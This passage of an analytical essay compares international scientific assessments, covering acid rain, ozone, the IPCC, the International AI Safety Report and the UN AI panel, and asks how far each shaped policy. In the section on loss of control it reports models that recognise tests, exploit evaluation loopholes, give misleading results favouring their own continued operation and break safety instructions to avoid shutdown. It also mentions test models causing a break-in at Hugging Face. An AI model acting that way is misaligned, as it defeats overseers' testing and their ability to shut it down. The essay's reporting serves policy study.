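This continuity supports the claim that relationships can survive the loss of a sponsor, but the shared understanding has lasted less well. Liu Chong, a Chinese researcher who took part in both the 2020 review and the Shanghai meeting, wrote that earlier points of consensus were weakening. In his account, translated in Sinification's *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*, American scholars used to say that the United States could accept being vulnerable to China, but in Shanghai a well-known American said the country could accept retaliation with a few warheads, not with dozens or hundreds.

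The Americans may have meant their concession to cover only the small arsenal China had when they first made it, in which case they did not go back on their word. The earlier participants had agreed on a phrase without saying how many warheads it covered, and this gap became apparent only when the number grew. Experts who now agree that some AI capability is "dangerous" could have the same problem once models improve, unless they specify what they would measure and what level would worry them.

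Practical proposals have survived better than broad concepts. The old talks covered advance notice of missile launches, which would reduce the chance of one side mistaking a test for an attack. American and Chinese experts were still only recommending this in July 2025, at a separate dialogue in Shanghai. Peach reports that the American delegation briefed State Department officials on its return. She finds modest hope in the American and Chinese leaders' 2024 statement that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons.

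## What made environmental assessments influential

In the early 1990s, European governments negotiated limits on sulphur pollution to reduce acid rain. They based the negotiations on estimates of how much acid the soil in each place could take, with help from a computer model built by an East-West research institute. Many other environmental assessments have had little visible effect on governments, and researchers have compared the successes with the failures to find out why.

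### Relevant, sound and fair

The Global Environmental Assessment project, an international research programme, studied assessments of climate change, biodiversity, acid rain and other problems. Its members first expected an assessment's influence to depend on what its report contained and how the institution behind it earned scientific trust. *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* (Clark, Mitchell and Cash, 2006) reports that the first round of case studies changed their minds. In almost every case, assessments influenced people mainly through the meetings, data-gathering and argument before and after publication, rather than through the report itself.

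The team also concluded that an assessment needed more than good science to be influential. It seemed to need at least some salience, credibility and legitimacy, and it could fail even with all three. An assessment is salient if potential users think it bears on decisions they have to make, credible if they think the science is sound, and legitimate if they think the process was fair and took their concerns into account.

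Users judge all three for themselves, so the same report can succeed in one country and fail in another. In one of the project's studies, Frank Biermann examined why global assessments of climate and biodiversity had much less influence in India than in developed countries. Indian officials could accept every measurement in a report and still suspect that the problem had been framed to suit someone else.

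Raising one of these qualities often lowers another. If organisers choose authors only by their scientific record, most may come from a few rich countries, and governments elsewhere will have less reason to think the process fair. Adding authors those governments trust makes the report more legitimate but may reduce its expertise. Pressing scientists to answer the question a minister faces next month makes their work more relevant but can lead them to go beyond what they know. Clark, Mitchell and colleagues argue in *Information as Influence* that institutions can manage these tensions through their rules on who takes part, how to frame the problem and what to cover.

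This framework is a good checklist, but the evidence for it is modest. Clark and colleagues say they set out to explore propositions rather than test hypotheses. Their case studies also reach different conclusions about how much an assessment's design matters. Liliana Andonova attributes the different responses of Polish and Bulgarian officials to differences in how the assessments were run, but Stacy VanDeveer thinks acid rain assessments gained influence in Central and Eastern Europe largely because the political context changed, not because the assessments did. The reasoning may also be circular, because people asked about an assessment that governments followed will tend to remember it as relevant, sound and fair.

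### How a computer model shaped a treaty

The early history of acid rain shows that a correct finding can achieve little by itself. The English chemist Robert Angus Smith published a detailed report on Manchester's rain in 1852 and later coined the term "acid rain", but almost every later investigator ignored him. Eville Gorham worked out many of the effects of acid rain on lakes and soils between 1955 and 1963, and was met with what he called a "thundering silence".

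In October 1967, the Swedish scientist Svante Odén wrote a deliberately provocative newspaper article that described acid rain as chemical warfare among European nations. The Swedish government took up the issue within weeks, but officials from other Western countries insisted that sulphur was a local problem that taller chimneys would solve. *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019) reports that a Swedish delegate changed their minds by pointing out that radioactivity from Chinese nuclear tests had travelled between continents.

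Eleven countries then measured how far sulphur travelled. Their scientists drew up "blame matrices", tables that estimated how much of each country's pollution came from each of the others. They reported in 1977 that emissions from other countries measurably affected the air in every European country. Two years later, governments from both sides of the Cold War signed a convention on air pollution that included a joint monitoring programme.

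The first sulphur agreement under the convention, signed in 1985, required every member to cut emissions by 30%. This uniform cut didn't account for where the sulphur fell, even though limestone neutralises acid and granite doesn't. Scientists therefore proposed the critical load, the amount of acid an ecosystem can receive each year without long-term damage. In 1988 the convention's governing body decided to base new negotiations on critical loads, and asked every member to map its own.

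The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria had been building a model called RAINS since 1983. It linked each country's energy use to its emissions, estimated where the wind would carry them, compared the amount deposited with what the soil could tolerate, and included the cost of pollution controls. Negotiators could use it to estimate what a proposed cut would achieve or to find the cheapest way to reach a chosen goal, usually within minutes.

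A simplified example shows why the answers mattered. Suppose two countries each emit 100 units of sulphur, and 80% of the first country's sulphur lands on sensitive soil, compared with 20% of the second's. If both cut emissions by 60%, sensitive soil receives 48 fewer units from the first country and 12 fewer from the second, so 120 units of cuts produce a reduction of 60. The first country could achieve the same reduction alone by cutting 75 units. If every unit costs the same to remove, this would be more than a third cheaper, but the first country would pay for all of it.

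Unequal cuts were politically difficult. In *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems* (Hordijk and Amann, 2007), two leaders of the IIASA work recall that negotiators had been set on a uniform cut of 60% and were slow to accept anything else. In 1992 the negotiators asked for a range of scenarios. One of them would leave 7% of ecosystems above their critical loads, compared with 30% in 1990. With minor changes, that scenario became the basis of the protocol that 33 governments signed in Oslo in 1994.

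Hordijk and Amann attribute the negotiators' trust partly to the institute. Scientific organisations in East and West funded it, and its researchers came from many countries, so nobody could dismiss the results as Swedish or Russian. The modellers also reviewed the input data with each country and held training workshops. These steps match the framework closely, since a country that has mapped its own soils and checked its own figures will find it hard to call the results foreign propaganda.

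Hordijk and Amann are describing their own success, but Grennfelt and colleagues confirm that RAINS was the official model behind the 1994 agreement. Their confirmation isn't fully independent, since Grennfelt helped develop critical loads. Still, the chain from the scenario negotiators requested to the numbers they signed is short and specific. Of the four tests for a channel, this case passes the one about identifiable decisions more clearly than the ABM Treaty does.

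### Whether the treaty cleaned the air

European sulphur emissions have fallen by 80% or more since their peak around 1980–1990, but this alone doesn't show that the agreements caused the fall. In Eastern Europe, emissions fell substantially only after the communist governments and much of their heavy industry collapsed around 1990, although several of those countries had signed the 1985 protocol.

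Aakvik and Tjøtta (2011), in *Do collective actions clear common air?*, compared changes in emissions between countries that had ratified a protocol and those that hadn't, using data from 30 European countries from 1960 to 2002. After allowing for each country's own trend, they found no significant effect of either the 1985 or the 1994 agreement. Finus and Tjotta (2003), in *The Oslo protocol on sulfur reduction*, estimated what each country would have done in its own interest without a treaty, and found that the 1994 targets were not much more ambitious.

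Isaksen (2018) is more favourable. It re-examined the first three emissions protocols, from 1985, 1988 and 1991, and found that they had directly led to sizeable reductions. It did not cover the 1994 agreement, so the best evidence that a protocol cut sulphur emissions concerns the crude 30% rule, which predates the model's role in the talks.

The studies that find no effect may miss some of what the assessments did. A government that declined to ratify could still learn from the maps and the model. If it then cut its emissions, the treaty would look less effective in a comparison of countries that ratified with those that didn't. But the fall in pollution doesn't prove that the assessment worked either. Hordijk and Amann say the 1994 plan saved several billion euros a year compared with equal cuts. This is plausible, but the figure compares the treaty with a plan the negotiators dropped,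 not with what governments would have done without a treaty.

The case for the convention as a lasting channel is stronger. It began when East and West had few other contacts. As Keohane's theory predicts, it continued after the governments on one side had disappeared, and its members kept finding new uses for it. In 1999 they agreed to limit four pollutants at once, because nitrogen gases and other compounds interact and a separate treaty for each had become inefficient. After 2000, human health replaced lakes and forests as the main concern, and in 2012 the members added fine particles to the 1999 agreement.

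### The ozone treaty and Barrett's objection

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Its negotiators expected the science to change, so the treaty requires members to review its limits at least every four years and to convene panels of experts beforehand. The panels' findings are salient because they reach governments when they have a decision to make. Members tightened the limits in 1990 and several times afterwards.

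The economist Scott Barrett argues that the Montreal Protocol succeeded because it changed what each government gained by joining, and that the experts' reports were much less important. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and companies found fairly cheap substitutes. Without the trade restrictions, a country could have refused to join and attracted the factories that members were closing. Because of the restrictions, a country that stayed out would lose customers and suppliers, and it would lose more of them as more countries joined.

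Climate change is a rough comparison, but it supports Barrett's view. Governments have commissioned enormous scientific reports, yet few countries accepted binding limits under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, and some later abandoned them. Tol (2022) points out in *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation* that Barrett and other economists had foreseen this difficulty before the negotiations began. Better reports don't change the fact that a country that cuts its emissions bears the cost while every country shares the benefit.

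One reply is that trade measures explain why countries joined but not what the treaty required of them. Someone still had to establish which chemicals did the damage and how quickly industry could replace them. In 1987, the substitutes also looked cheaper to some than to others. Experts from the affected industries on the technical panels could tell governments which uses of CFCs had a workable alternative. Governments would also have had little reason to threaten trade measures if they hadn't believed the ozone layer was in danger.

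These replies are good, but they don't refute most of Barrett's argument. Expert panels probably helped governments tighten an agreement that incentives were already sustaining. That is a problem for anyone who hopes AI assessments will matter more once leverage fades. A threat to restrict trade works only while the countries making it control something others need. If they lose that control, the panels may remain without the incentives that made countries act on their findings.

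### The IPCC and the price of approval

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, produces its assessments. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau selects authors for their expertise and for a balance of regions, disciplines and institutions. The authors work towards agreement through discussion rather than by voting. Where they can't agree, they use standard terms tied to ranges of probability, and may set out competing interpretations. Outside reviewers comment on several drafts.

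Government representatives then go through the summary for policymakers line by line, and a sentence stays only if they all accept it. This gives the summary legitimacy, because a government can't easily disown a finding its own delegate approved. It also makes the remaining warnings more believable. If oil exporters and small island states accept the same sentence about the dangers of warming, it is unlikely to be wildly exaggerated.

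Tol, an economist who has worked on IPCC reports, thinks the sacrifice is too great. His clearest example comes from the report published in 2014. The second-to-last draft of its summary drew on research suggesting that negotiations over binding national targets would probably fail. Government representatives removed the passage. That December, at talks in Lima, governments gave up on binding targets and let each country propose its own. Senior negotiators had been openly discussing this change for years, so the summary omitted something many of its readers already knew.

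An earlier dispute shows how legitimacy and credibility can conflict. Economists often value a health risk by what people would pay to avoid it. If someone in a rich country would pay $500 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, and someone in a poor country could pay only $20, this method values a life at $5 million in the first country and $200,000 in the second. When a chapter of the IPCC's second report used this method, poorer countries, particularly India, objected strongly, and the report's summary rejected the chapter.

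Tol regards that as political interference with published research, but the objection was also ethical. Economists have no special authority to decide whether a poor person's death should count for less. An assessment that ignored the complaint might have remained credible to economists but not to most of the world's governments.

A report can also be too relevant for some users. Switzerland opposed another chapter, officially because it had not been in the approved outline. Swiss officials admitted privately that they wanted advice, and that their real worry was that results from the models it covered would come too close to instructions on what carbon tax governments should set.

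Tol has a stake in these disputes because he considers some of his own research neglected, and he relies partly on his own observations. His account still helps correct the common charge that consensus makes the IPCC cautious. He says governments will grudgingly accept a warning that their plans are too weak but resist being told that past policies failed. He also complains that high-emission scenarios dominate the 2021–22 report although they assume an implausible return to coal. If he is right, government approval makes the summaries cautious about blaming governments, but not always about describing the danger.

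The criticism that the IPCC is slow is easier to support. It completed six main reports in its first 37 years, and Tol notes that the gaps between them have grown. Scenarios take years to get from the researchers who design them into the studies the IPCC reviews. The International Energy Agency doesn't depend on such a long process and can update its scenarios every year. Tol proposes moving control of the IPCC to national research authorities. This might make it less protective of past policy, but the finance and energy ministries that have to act could also feel less bound by its findings.

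### The American withdrawal

In January 2026, the United States announced that it was withdrawing from the IPCC and other international climate bodies. Few scientific channels have faced such a test of durability, because the United States has money and a large share of the world's climate scientists.

The IPCC's rules give it some protection from the American withdrawal. Organisations as well as governments can nominate authors, so American scientists can take part even if the US government nominates nobody. Money is a simpler problem, because other members can replace the American contribution if they choose to. A late report wouldn't by itself show that the withdrawal had done damage, because the gaps between reports were already growing before it, and in 2022 the IPCC had not set a publication date for its next main report.

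Research on earlier withdrawals suggests that a body can usually survive the loss of one member, though the effect on its influence may be worse. Without an American delegate, governments could approve a blunter summary, but American officials would not have agreed to any of it. The body would still serve its remaining members, but it would lose the country it most needed to persuade.

### What is harder with AI

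Companies replace AI systems within months, whereas the chemistry of sulphur did not change while governments negotiated over it. An AI assessment on the IPCC's schedule would therefore be badly out of date when it appeared. RAINS may be a better example to follow, because its builders kept updating it and negotiators could use it to answer new questions without waiting for another report.

Scientists could study acid rain without asking polluters for data, because anyone can collect rain. Sweden set up a network in 1947 to measure what fell on its fields, and a European network followed in 1954. These measurements allowed Odén to show that the rain was becoming more acidic. By contrast, the companies that build AI models hold most of the important facts about them. Bommasani notes that even basic evidence on what people use the models for remains minimal, although NeurIPS, the field's leading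 conference, received more than 25,000 papers in 2025.

IIASA could win trust by putting its data online, but an AI assessor can't publish a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends tiered disclosure, in which some readers would see more than others. That would probably improve the science, but a government outside the inner tier would have to take the conclusions on trust. Between rivals, credibility and legitimacy would then conflict from the start.

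The lack of agreed measurements may be the most serious difference. Nuclear and aerospace engineers can list the ways a reactor or an aircraft might fail, estimate how likely each part is to break, and combine the estimates into an overall risk. Jackson and colleagues point out that this method doesn't carry over easily to AI models, because people use them for almost anything and they can fail in ways nobody listed. European rules call for companies to use "state of the art" risk modelling but don't define it, and experts don't agree on what it is.

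Negotiators working on AI have nothing like a critical load, the measured level at which harm begins. They have benchmark scores, but those depend heavily on who chooses the tests, as the conflicting estimates of DeepSeek's lag behind the frontier show.

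## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel

Governments can now draw on two international scientific assessments of AI. Yoshua Bengio chairs one, the International AI Safety Report ("the Report"), and co-chairs the other, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI ("the panel"). Unlike the IPCC, neither needs governments to approve its text line by line. The US government declined to support the Report's latest edition and voted against appointing the panel's members.

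### Who writes and who decides

| | The Report | The UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bletchley Park summit, November 2023 | General Assembly resolution, August 2025 |
| Subject | New risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military |
| Who chooses the experts | The chair appoints writers, and governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General proposes 40 members, and the General Assembly appoints them |
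| Who settles the text | The chair and the writing team | The 40 members |
| Staff | Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Montreal | The UN's digital technology office, its telecommunications agency (ITU) and UNESCO |
| Published so far | Interim report (May 2024), first edition (January 2025), two short updates, second edition (February 2026) | Preliminary report (July 2026) |

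The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety principles and procedures* gave the Report's chair, Bengio, the final decision on the scope, writers and wording of the first publications. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state that the whole writing team of more than 30 members jointly had full discretion over the content, though the chair kept ultimate responsibility.

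More than 100 experts contributed to that edition, including nominees of 29 countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The nominees commented on drafts but could not block any of the text. If experts still disagree after discussion, the Report can note the dissenting views, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024).

The UN chose its experts more openly. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) required the Secretary-General to advertise the posts and recommend 40 people. No more than two could share a nationality or an employer, and none could work for the UN. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. They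 serve for three years and speak only for themselves.

Governments disagreed about how much control they should have over the panel. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in guiding the panel and a larger role in nominating experts, while richer countries strongly opposed giving governments any way to influence it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had suggested a compromise in which an advisory council would review the annual report and could add footnotes. The General Assembly did not create such a council, and nobody at the UN reviews or approves the panel's findings.

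Governments do not approve the text, which makes it harder for them to delete an awkward finding but also easier to ignore it.

Both bodies have provisional support. The UK government (2025) promised to provide the Report's secretariat until countries agreed on a long-term international home, and in 2026 the secretariat was still in Britain's institute. The panel has to rely on existing UN resources and voluntary donations, and the UN is short of cash because member states pay late. In 2027 the General Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that called for the panel, and it could then change or end the panel's work before the members' terms finish in February 2029.

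### The vote on forty scientists

The General Assembly created the panel by consensus, but on February 12, 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel's members. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The other 72 member states did not vote.

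The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Inquirer reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, as did Russia and China. China's delegate wanted the panel to treat capacity-building (helping poorer countries develop and use AI) as a "core issue".

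Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, because of his links to Russian state institutions. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists him as a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank, and also lists a research director at the American technology company Meta. Members must disclose their conflicts of interest, but in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain that the public can't see individual declarations. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but doesn't disclose how much they gave or on what conditions.

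Tucker and colleagues say this is not evidence that donors or companies have captured the panel. Dignum also served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so the criticism doesn't come from people who wanted the panel to fail. Publishing the declarations would be cheap, and the European Medicines Agency already publishes those of its own experts.

### Six weeks of writing, two days in Geneva

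The panel first met on March 3, 2026, and released its preliminary report on July 1. According to a United Nations transcript of the launch, co-chair Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, said members had written the report in about a month and a half, with figures up to May.

Much of the preliminary report concerns the concentration of AI in a few places. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%. Private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025. Most governments, including many in rich countries, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models for themselves.

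The panel also examines what makes AI useful. In India, for example, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The panel attributes the benefit partly to an existing care network, which made sure patients who needed treatment got it.

The preliminary report was supposed to inform the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on July 6 and 7. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) call the Dialogue the first international AI forum to seat all 193 UN members alongside companies, researchers and campaigners. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first.

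Experts who discussed the Geneva meeting later that month had mixed opinions. Several thought the panel had helped widen the UN's attention from capacity-building to include safety and security, and some saw the meeting as the first real opportunity for poorer countries to influence global AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract. The preliminary report is unlikely to have changed many governments' positions, since it came out only five days before the meeting, after six months of consultations.

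The second Dialogue, planned for New York in May 2027, may be a better test because the panel's first full report is due in time for it. The chairs must also seek agreement among governments on priorities for AI governance, whereas the Geneva chairs only had to write a summary. If a finding from the full report appears in the agreed priorities, researchers will have a specific text to trace.

### How a warning about control developed

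Experts disagree strongly about whether people could lose control of advanced AI. The report's wording on this subject shows how experts can agree on an assessment without settling their main dispute.

Bengio later told Transformer that several of the worries were still theoretical when the first edition of the Report appeared in January 2025 (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). Over the next year, researchers saw early signs of deception and cheating in some frontier models.

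In the February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues wrote that models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. They listed this among the main developments since the first edition. The claim concerned only the reliability of tests, so a reader could accept it while thinking that no model would ever escape human control.

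The UN panel went further in July, warning of models that recognise when they are being tested and produce misleading results that favour their own continued operation. It also cited laboratory cases in which models broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It concluded that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents (models that can plan and act on their own) will follow instructions.

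That conclusion is easier to agree on than a probability. A scientist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and another who puts it at 50% can both accept that nobody can guarantee safety. At the launch, Ressa said that when 40 scientists have to agree, they build towards the centre, and the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

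The experts still disagree about how likely a disaster is and how soon it could happen. Among the field's pioneers, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton have warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, while Yann LeCun dismisses the idea. At the launch, Bengio called himself agnostic about whether progress will level off, as some researchers expect, or accelerate because AI does more of the research on AI, as others fear.

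A phrase without a number can hide such differences until they matter, as it did in the US–China nuclear talks. Governments may likewise all accept that control "is not guaranteed" and then find they disagree about how much risk would justify stopping a training run.

The panel has a mandate to document disagreement as well as consensus. Its members affirm only a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues object that this obscures the differences between members. They want the panel to define consensus, explain how it treats minority views, and present competing positions with a stated level of confidence. On the day of the vote, Britain's delegate had similarly asked members to publish their rules for managing differences of opinion. The criticism seems right, because officials need to know which findings a few dissenters would reject and which nearly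 everyone accepts.

The panel is more open about conflicting evidence on jobs. It cites an American study that found a relative fall of about 15% in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data that show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes the difference as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the American figure covers only young workers in exposed jobs, so the results may differ partly because the studies measured different groups. Bengio said at the launch that such studies take a year or two, by which time the models have changed.

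### What governments have done with the findings

The strongest claims of use concern laws in California and China. They come from a private meeting of policy experts in July 2026, which Tanner and colleagues summarised without naming the speakers.

According to the summary, the incident-reporting rules in SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, draw on both the Report and a separate study for the state. If so, the Report contributed to a binding rule, though the state's study alone may have been enough to produce the same rule.

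Participants also said that the Report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law and are driving later work to track those risks. This would be the more remarkable case, because China competes with the West and the Report has a British secretariat. The Report could have influenced Chinese policy through the adviser China nominated and the two senior advisers from Tsinghua University.

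Shared categories make it easier to compare incidents across countries, which would be useful for an emergency channel. However, these categories are fairly natural ways to divide up the subject, so Chinese officials could have arrived at them independently. Even if the officials borrowed the categories, they may have decided what to regulate before choosing what to call it.

Other evidence of influence shows at most support for an argument. In Geneva, the EU's representative spoke of the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline. That statement helps justify bodies like the panel, but it doesn't show that their findings led the EU to change a policy.

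Some governments have simply passed the Report on. Kyle (2025), then Britain's technology secretary, sent the first edition to the chair of a parliamentary committee in January 2025. The Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) summarises it for the public and lists the Australians who contributed. These documents show that officials knew about the Report, which is necessary but far from sufficient for it to influence them.

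| Trace | What it most plausibly shows |
|---|---|
| Incident-reporting rules in California | Support for an argument, possibly a changed decision |
| Risk categories in Chinese law | Borrowed terms, if the account is right |
| EU statement in Geneva | Support for having an assessment |
| Letter to a British committee chair | A mention |
| Australian government web page | A mention |

None of this shows that either assessment changed a government's decision. The record is short, since the Report's first full edition is less than two years old and the panel has published only a preliminary report. The acid rain model RAINS also took years to influence a treaty, but negotiators could use it to estimate what a particular emissions cut would achieve, and neither AI assessment can yet provide such estimates for a proposed rule.

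The best-documented decision that either body has influenced is the choice of scope for the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Bengio and colleagues narrowed that edition to risks at the frontier of AI, partly to complement the UN panel. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered.

### The American refusal

The 2025 edition carried the US Commerce Department's name. In February 2026, Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on drafts of the new edition but declined to sign the final version. It is unclear whether American officials objected to the content or were withdrawing from international commitments more generally. The second explanation is plausible because the United States had announced its withdrawal from the IPCC that January.

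The refusal removed official American endorsement, and the United States is not on the list of countries that nominated advisers. Almost everything else continued. Researchers at Harvard, Stanford, MIT and Princeton helped write the new edition. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it, and China remained involved. The edition came out in time for the AI summit in India that month.

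This is good evidence that the Report can survive the loss of one government's support, even that of the most powerful one. Losing Britain would be much more serious, because it has provided the secretariat and no other country or organisation has agreed to take over. Labour kept the Report going after it replaced the Conservatives in July 2024.

Bengio may have understated the harm done by the American decision when he said "the greater the consensus around the world, the better". The US government has more power over the leading AI companies than any other government does. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department compelled Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days, as Tucker and colleagues recount. Shared findings are most useful when a government with that kind of power accepts them, and readers can no longer assume that Washington accepts the Report's.

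On the other hand, officials can learn from an assessment without endorsing it. American officials read the drafts closely enough to comment on them. After voting against the UN panel, the United States sent a White House adviser to Geneva, where she spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. Two Americans can also sit on the panel because members don't represent their governments. These links would make it easier for a later administration to return, although it would have no obligation to.

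### Two assessments and the same scientist

The Manushya Foundation, a civil society group, calls the UN scientific panel redundant because UNESCO and the ITU already work on the same issues. The United Nations replies that the panel is the first global scientific body devoted only to AI and that, unlike one-off reports, it will keep publishing. UNESCO and the ITU supply some of the panel's staff, which should reduce duplication.

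That reply doesn't address the Report, which already existed and also appears regularly. Even after the change of scope, both assessments cover jobs, biological weapons, cyberattacks and human autonomy. The best argument for having both is that they have different strengths. The Report gives more detail about frontier risks, and outside specialists, companies and civil society groups review its drafts. The panel has a formal connection to every UN member, including the many countries that have no adviser on the Report. Having both could also preserve some of the expertise if one lost its funding.

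Bengio's leadership of both the Report and the UN panel makes them easier to coordinate but weakens the case that they are independent. Two of the Report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are also panel members. Both bodies use the term "evidence dilemma" to mean that governments may act too early on weak evidence or wait for proof until it is too late to prevent harm. A phrase or conclusion that the two bodies share should not count as two separate confirmations.

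Tucker and colleagues note that the panel's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophe resembles the research interests of some of its most prominent members. They don't question those members' integrity, but they want to know how the panel chose its priorities. The other members limit Bengio's influence. They elected him, he shares the chair with Ressa, and he doesn't have the final say over wording that the Report's early rules gave him. It would still be better for someone else to lead one of the two bodies eventually, because this would help independence and because a channel that depends on one person may not outlast him.

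The critics also think the panel neglects harm that AI already causes, such as discrimination. This seems only partly fair, because the panel's summary of risks begins with sexual abuse images, deepfakes and chatbots linked to deaths, and turns to catastrophe later. The panel's broad scope may be a more serious problem. Its seven subject areas run from agriculture to child safety, and 40 part-time experts will struggle to examine all of them in depth every year. The Report's narrower scope probably makes it more useful to a government deciding how to test a new model, but less useful to one that mainly wants affordable AI in its own languages.

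### Speed and its price

The Report acknowledges that the field moves too fast for an annual publication. Two interim updates came out between the first and second editions. The UN panel plans short briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of existing rules before its full report in 2027.

Even a report written in six weeks can soon be out of date. Later in July, OpenAI's tests of unreleased models led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident supported the panel's earlier warning that test methods for AI agents were underdeveloped, but officials who wanted to know what had gone wrong had to use other sources.

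Writing in six weeks also left the panel far less time for review than the IPCC has in its cycle of several years. One sensible approach would be to reserve the annual reports for findings that change slowly, such as which evaluation methods work, and to use brief updates for new capabilities.

Faster publication won't remove the dependence on AI companies for evidence. The panel warns that developers largely design the safety tests for their own models and decide which results most governments see. Tucker and colleagues reply that the panel's claims about capabilities also rest heavily on evidence from developers or groups close to them. The panel can't easily avoid this because outsiders lack access to the models. But it could say how far each finding depends on what a company reports.

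### Facts without recommendations

Neither body recommends policies. At the UN launch, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the panel had not proposed an international organisation to check models before release. An AFP reporter pointed out that decades of describing climate science had not produced enough action.

Bengio answered that scientists should establish what is true, while governments and citizens decide what they want. If the panel made recommendations, he said, its work would become politicised and people would trust its evidence less. He pointed to the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as something to avoid. Ressa added that leaving out prescriptions made the preliminary report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

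This is a reasonable argument for an assessment that needs scientists from rival countries. The drawback may be that officials don't know what to do next. The Brazilian mayors in the tax-letter trial heard about a specific measure they could adopt, but a government told that AI agents may ignore instructions has no equally obvious next step.

The panel does give some advice. Its preliminary report suggests national and regional AI safety institutes may help countries build expertise, and a UN-proposed Global Fund on AI may help pay for computing power and talent. At the launch, Ressa said governments should regulate how systems manipulate people instead of policing individual pieces of content. She called this the preliminary report's "strongest directional claim".

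## The network of national AI institutes

National AI institutes can produce their own evidence by testing models, sometimes before a company releases them, whereas the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel mostly review other people's evidence. Nine countries and the European Union have linked their institutes in a network, and staff from most of them have run tests together. Joint testing probably builds closer working relationships than commenting on a draft, so the network is a good place to look for relationships that survive political changes.

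### Ten unequal members

Britain and the United States announced the first institutes around the Bletchley Park summit, to give their governments the technical ability to evaluate the newest models, as TIME reported. Other governments followed, and in November 2024 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched at a meeting in San Francisco with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members' *Mission statement* (2024) describes them as technical organisations.

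An institute's staff choose or build tests, run models on them, and read the transcripts to find out why a model succeeded or failed. Some members of the network have far more capacity for this than others. Britain's institute is the best funded in the world, with a budget of about £66 million a year, according to Reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025) records that Australia drew on experts from five outside organisations for the network's second joint test. Britain has coordinated the network since December 2025.

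### Three joint tests

The network ran three joint testing exercises in its first nine months.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Singapore for fraud and data leaks, Britain for hacking |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Four, unnamed |
| Material | Three public benchmarks | About 700 prompts in ten languages | About 160 tasks in nine languages, plus two hacking benchmarks |
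| United States listed | Yes | No | No |

The first exercise was a trial run to find out whether three institutes would get the same result from the same test. The staff knew that at least two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to tell strong models apart.

The Singaporean, British and American institutes initially got different results when they gave Meta's Llama model the same set of school maths problems, with eight worked examples. Singapore's institute measured 89.9% accuracy, Britain's 94.8% and the American one 96.4%. The staff exchanged code and transcripts and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and used different rules for picking out its final answer. After the correction, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

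These were friendly governments whose experts met every week. Rival governments could easily see a six-point gap as a sign of cheating, and to explain it, each would have to show the other its code.

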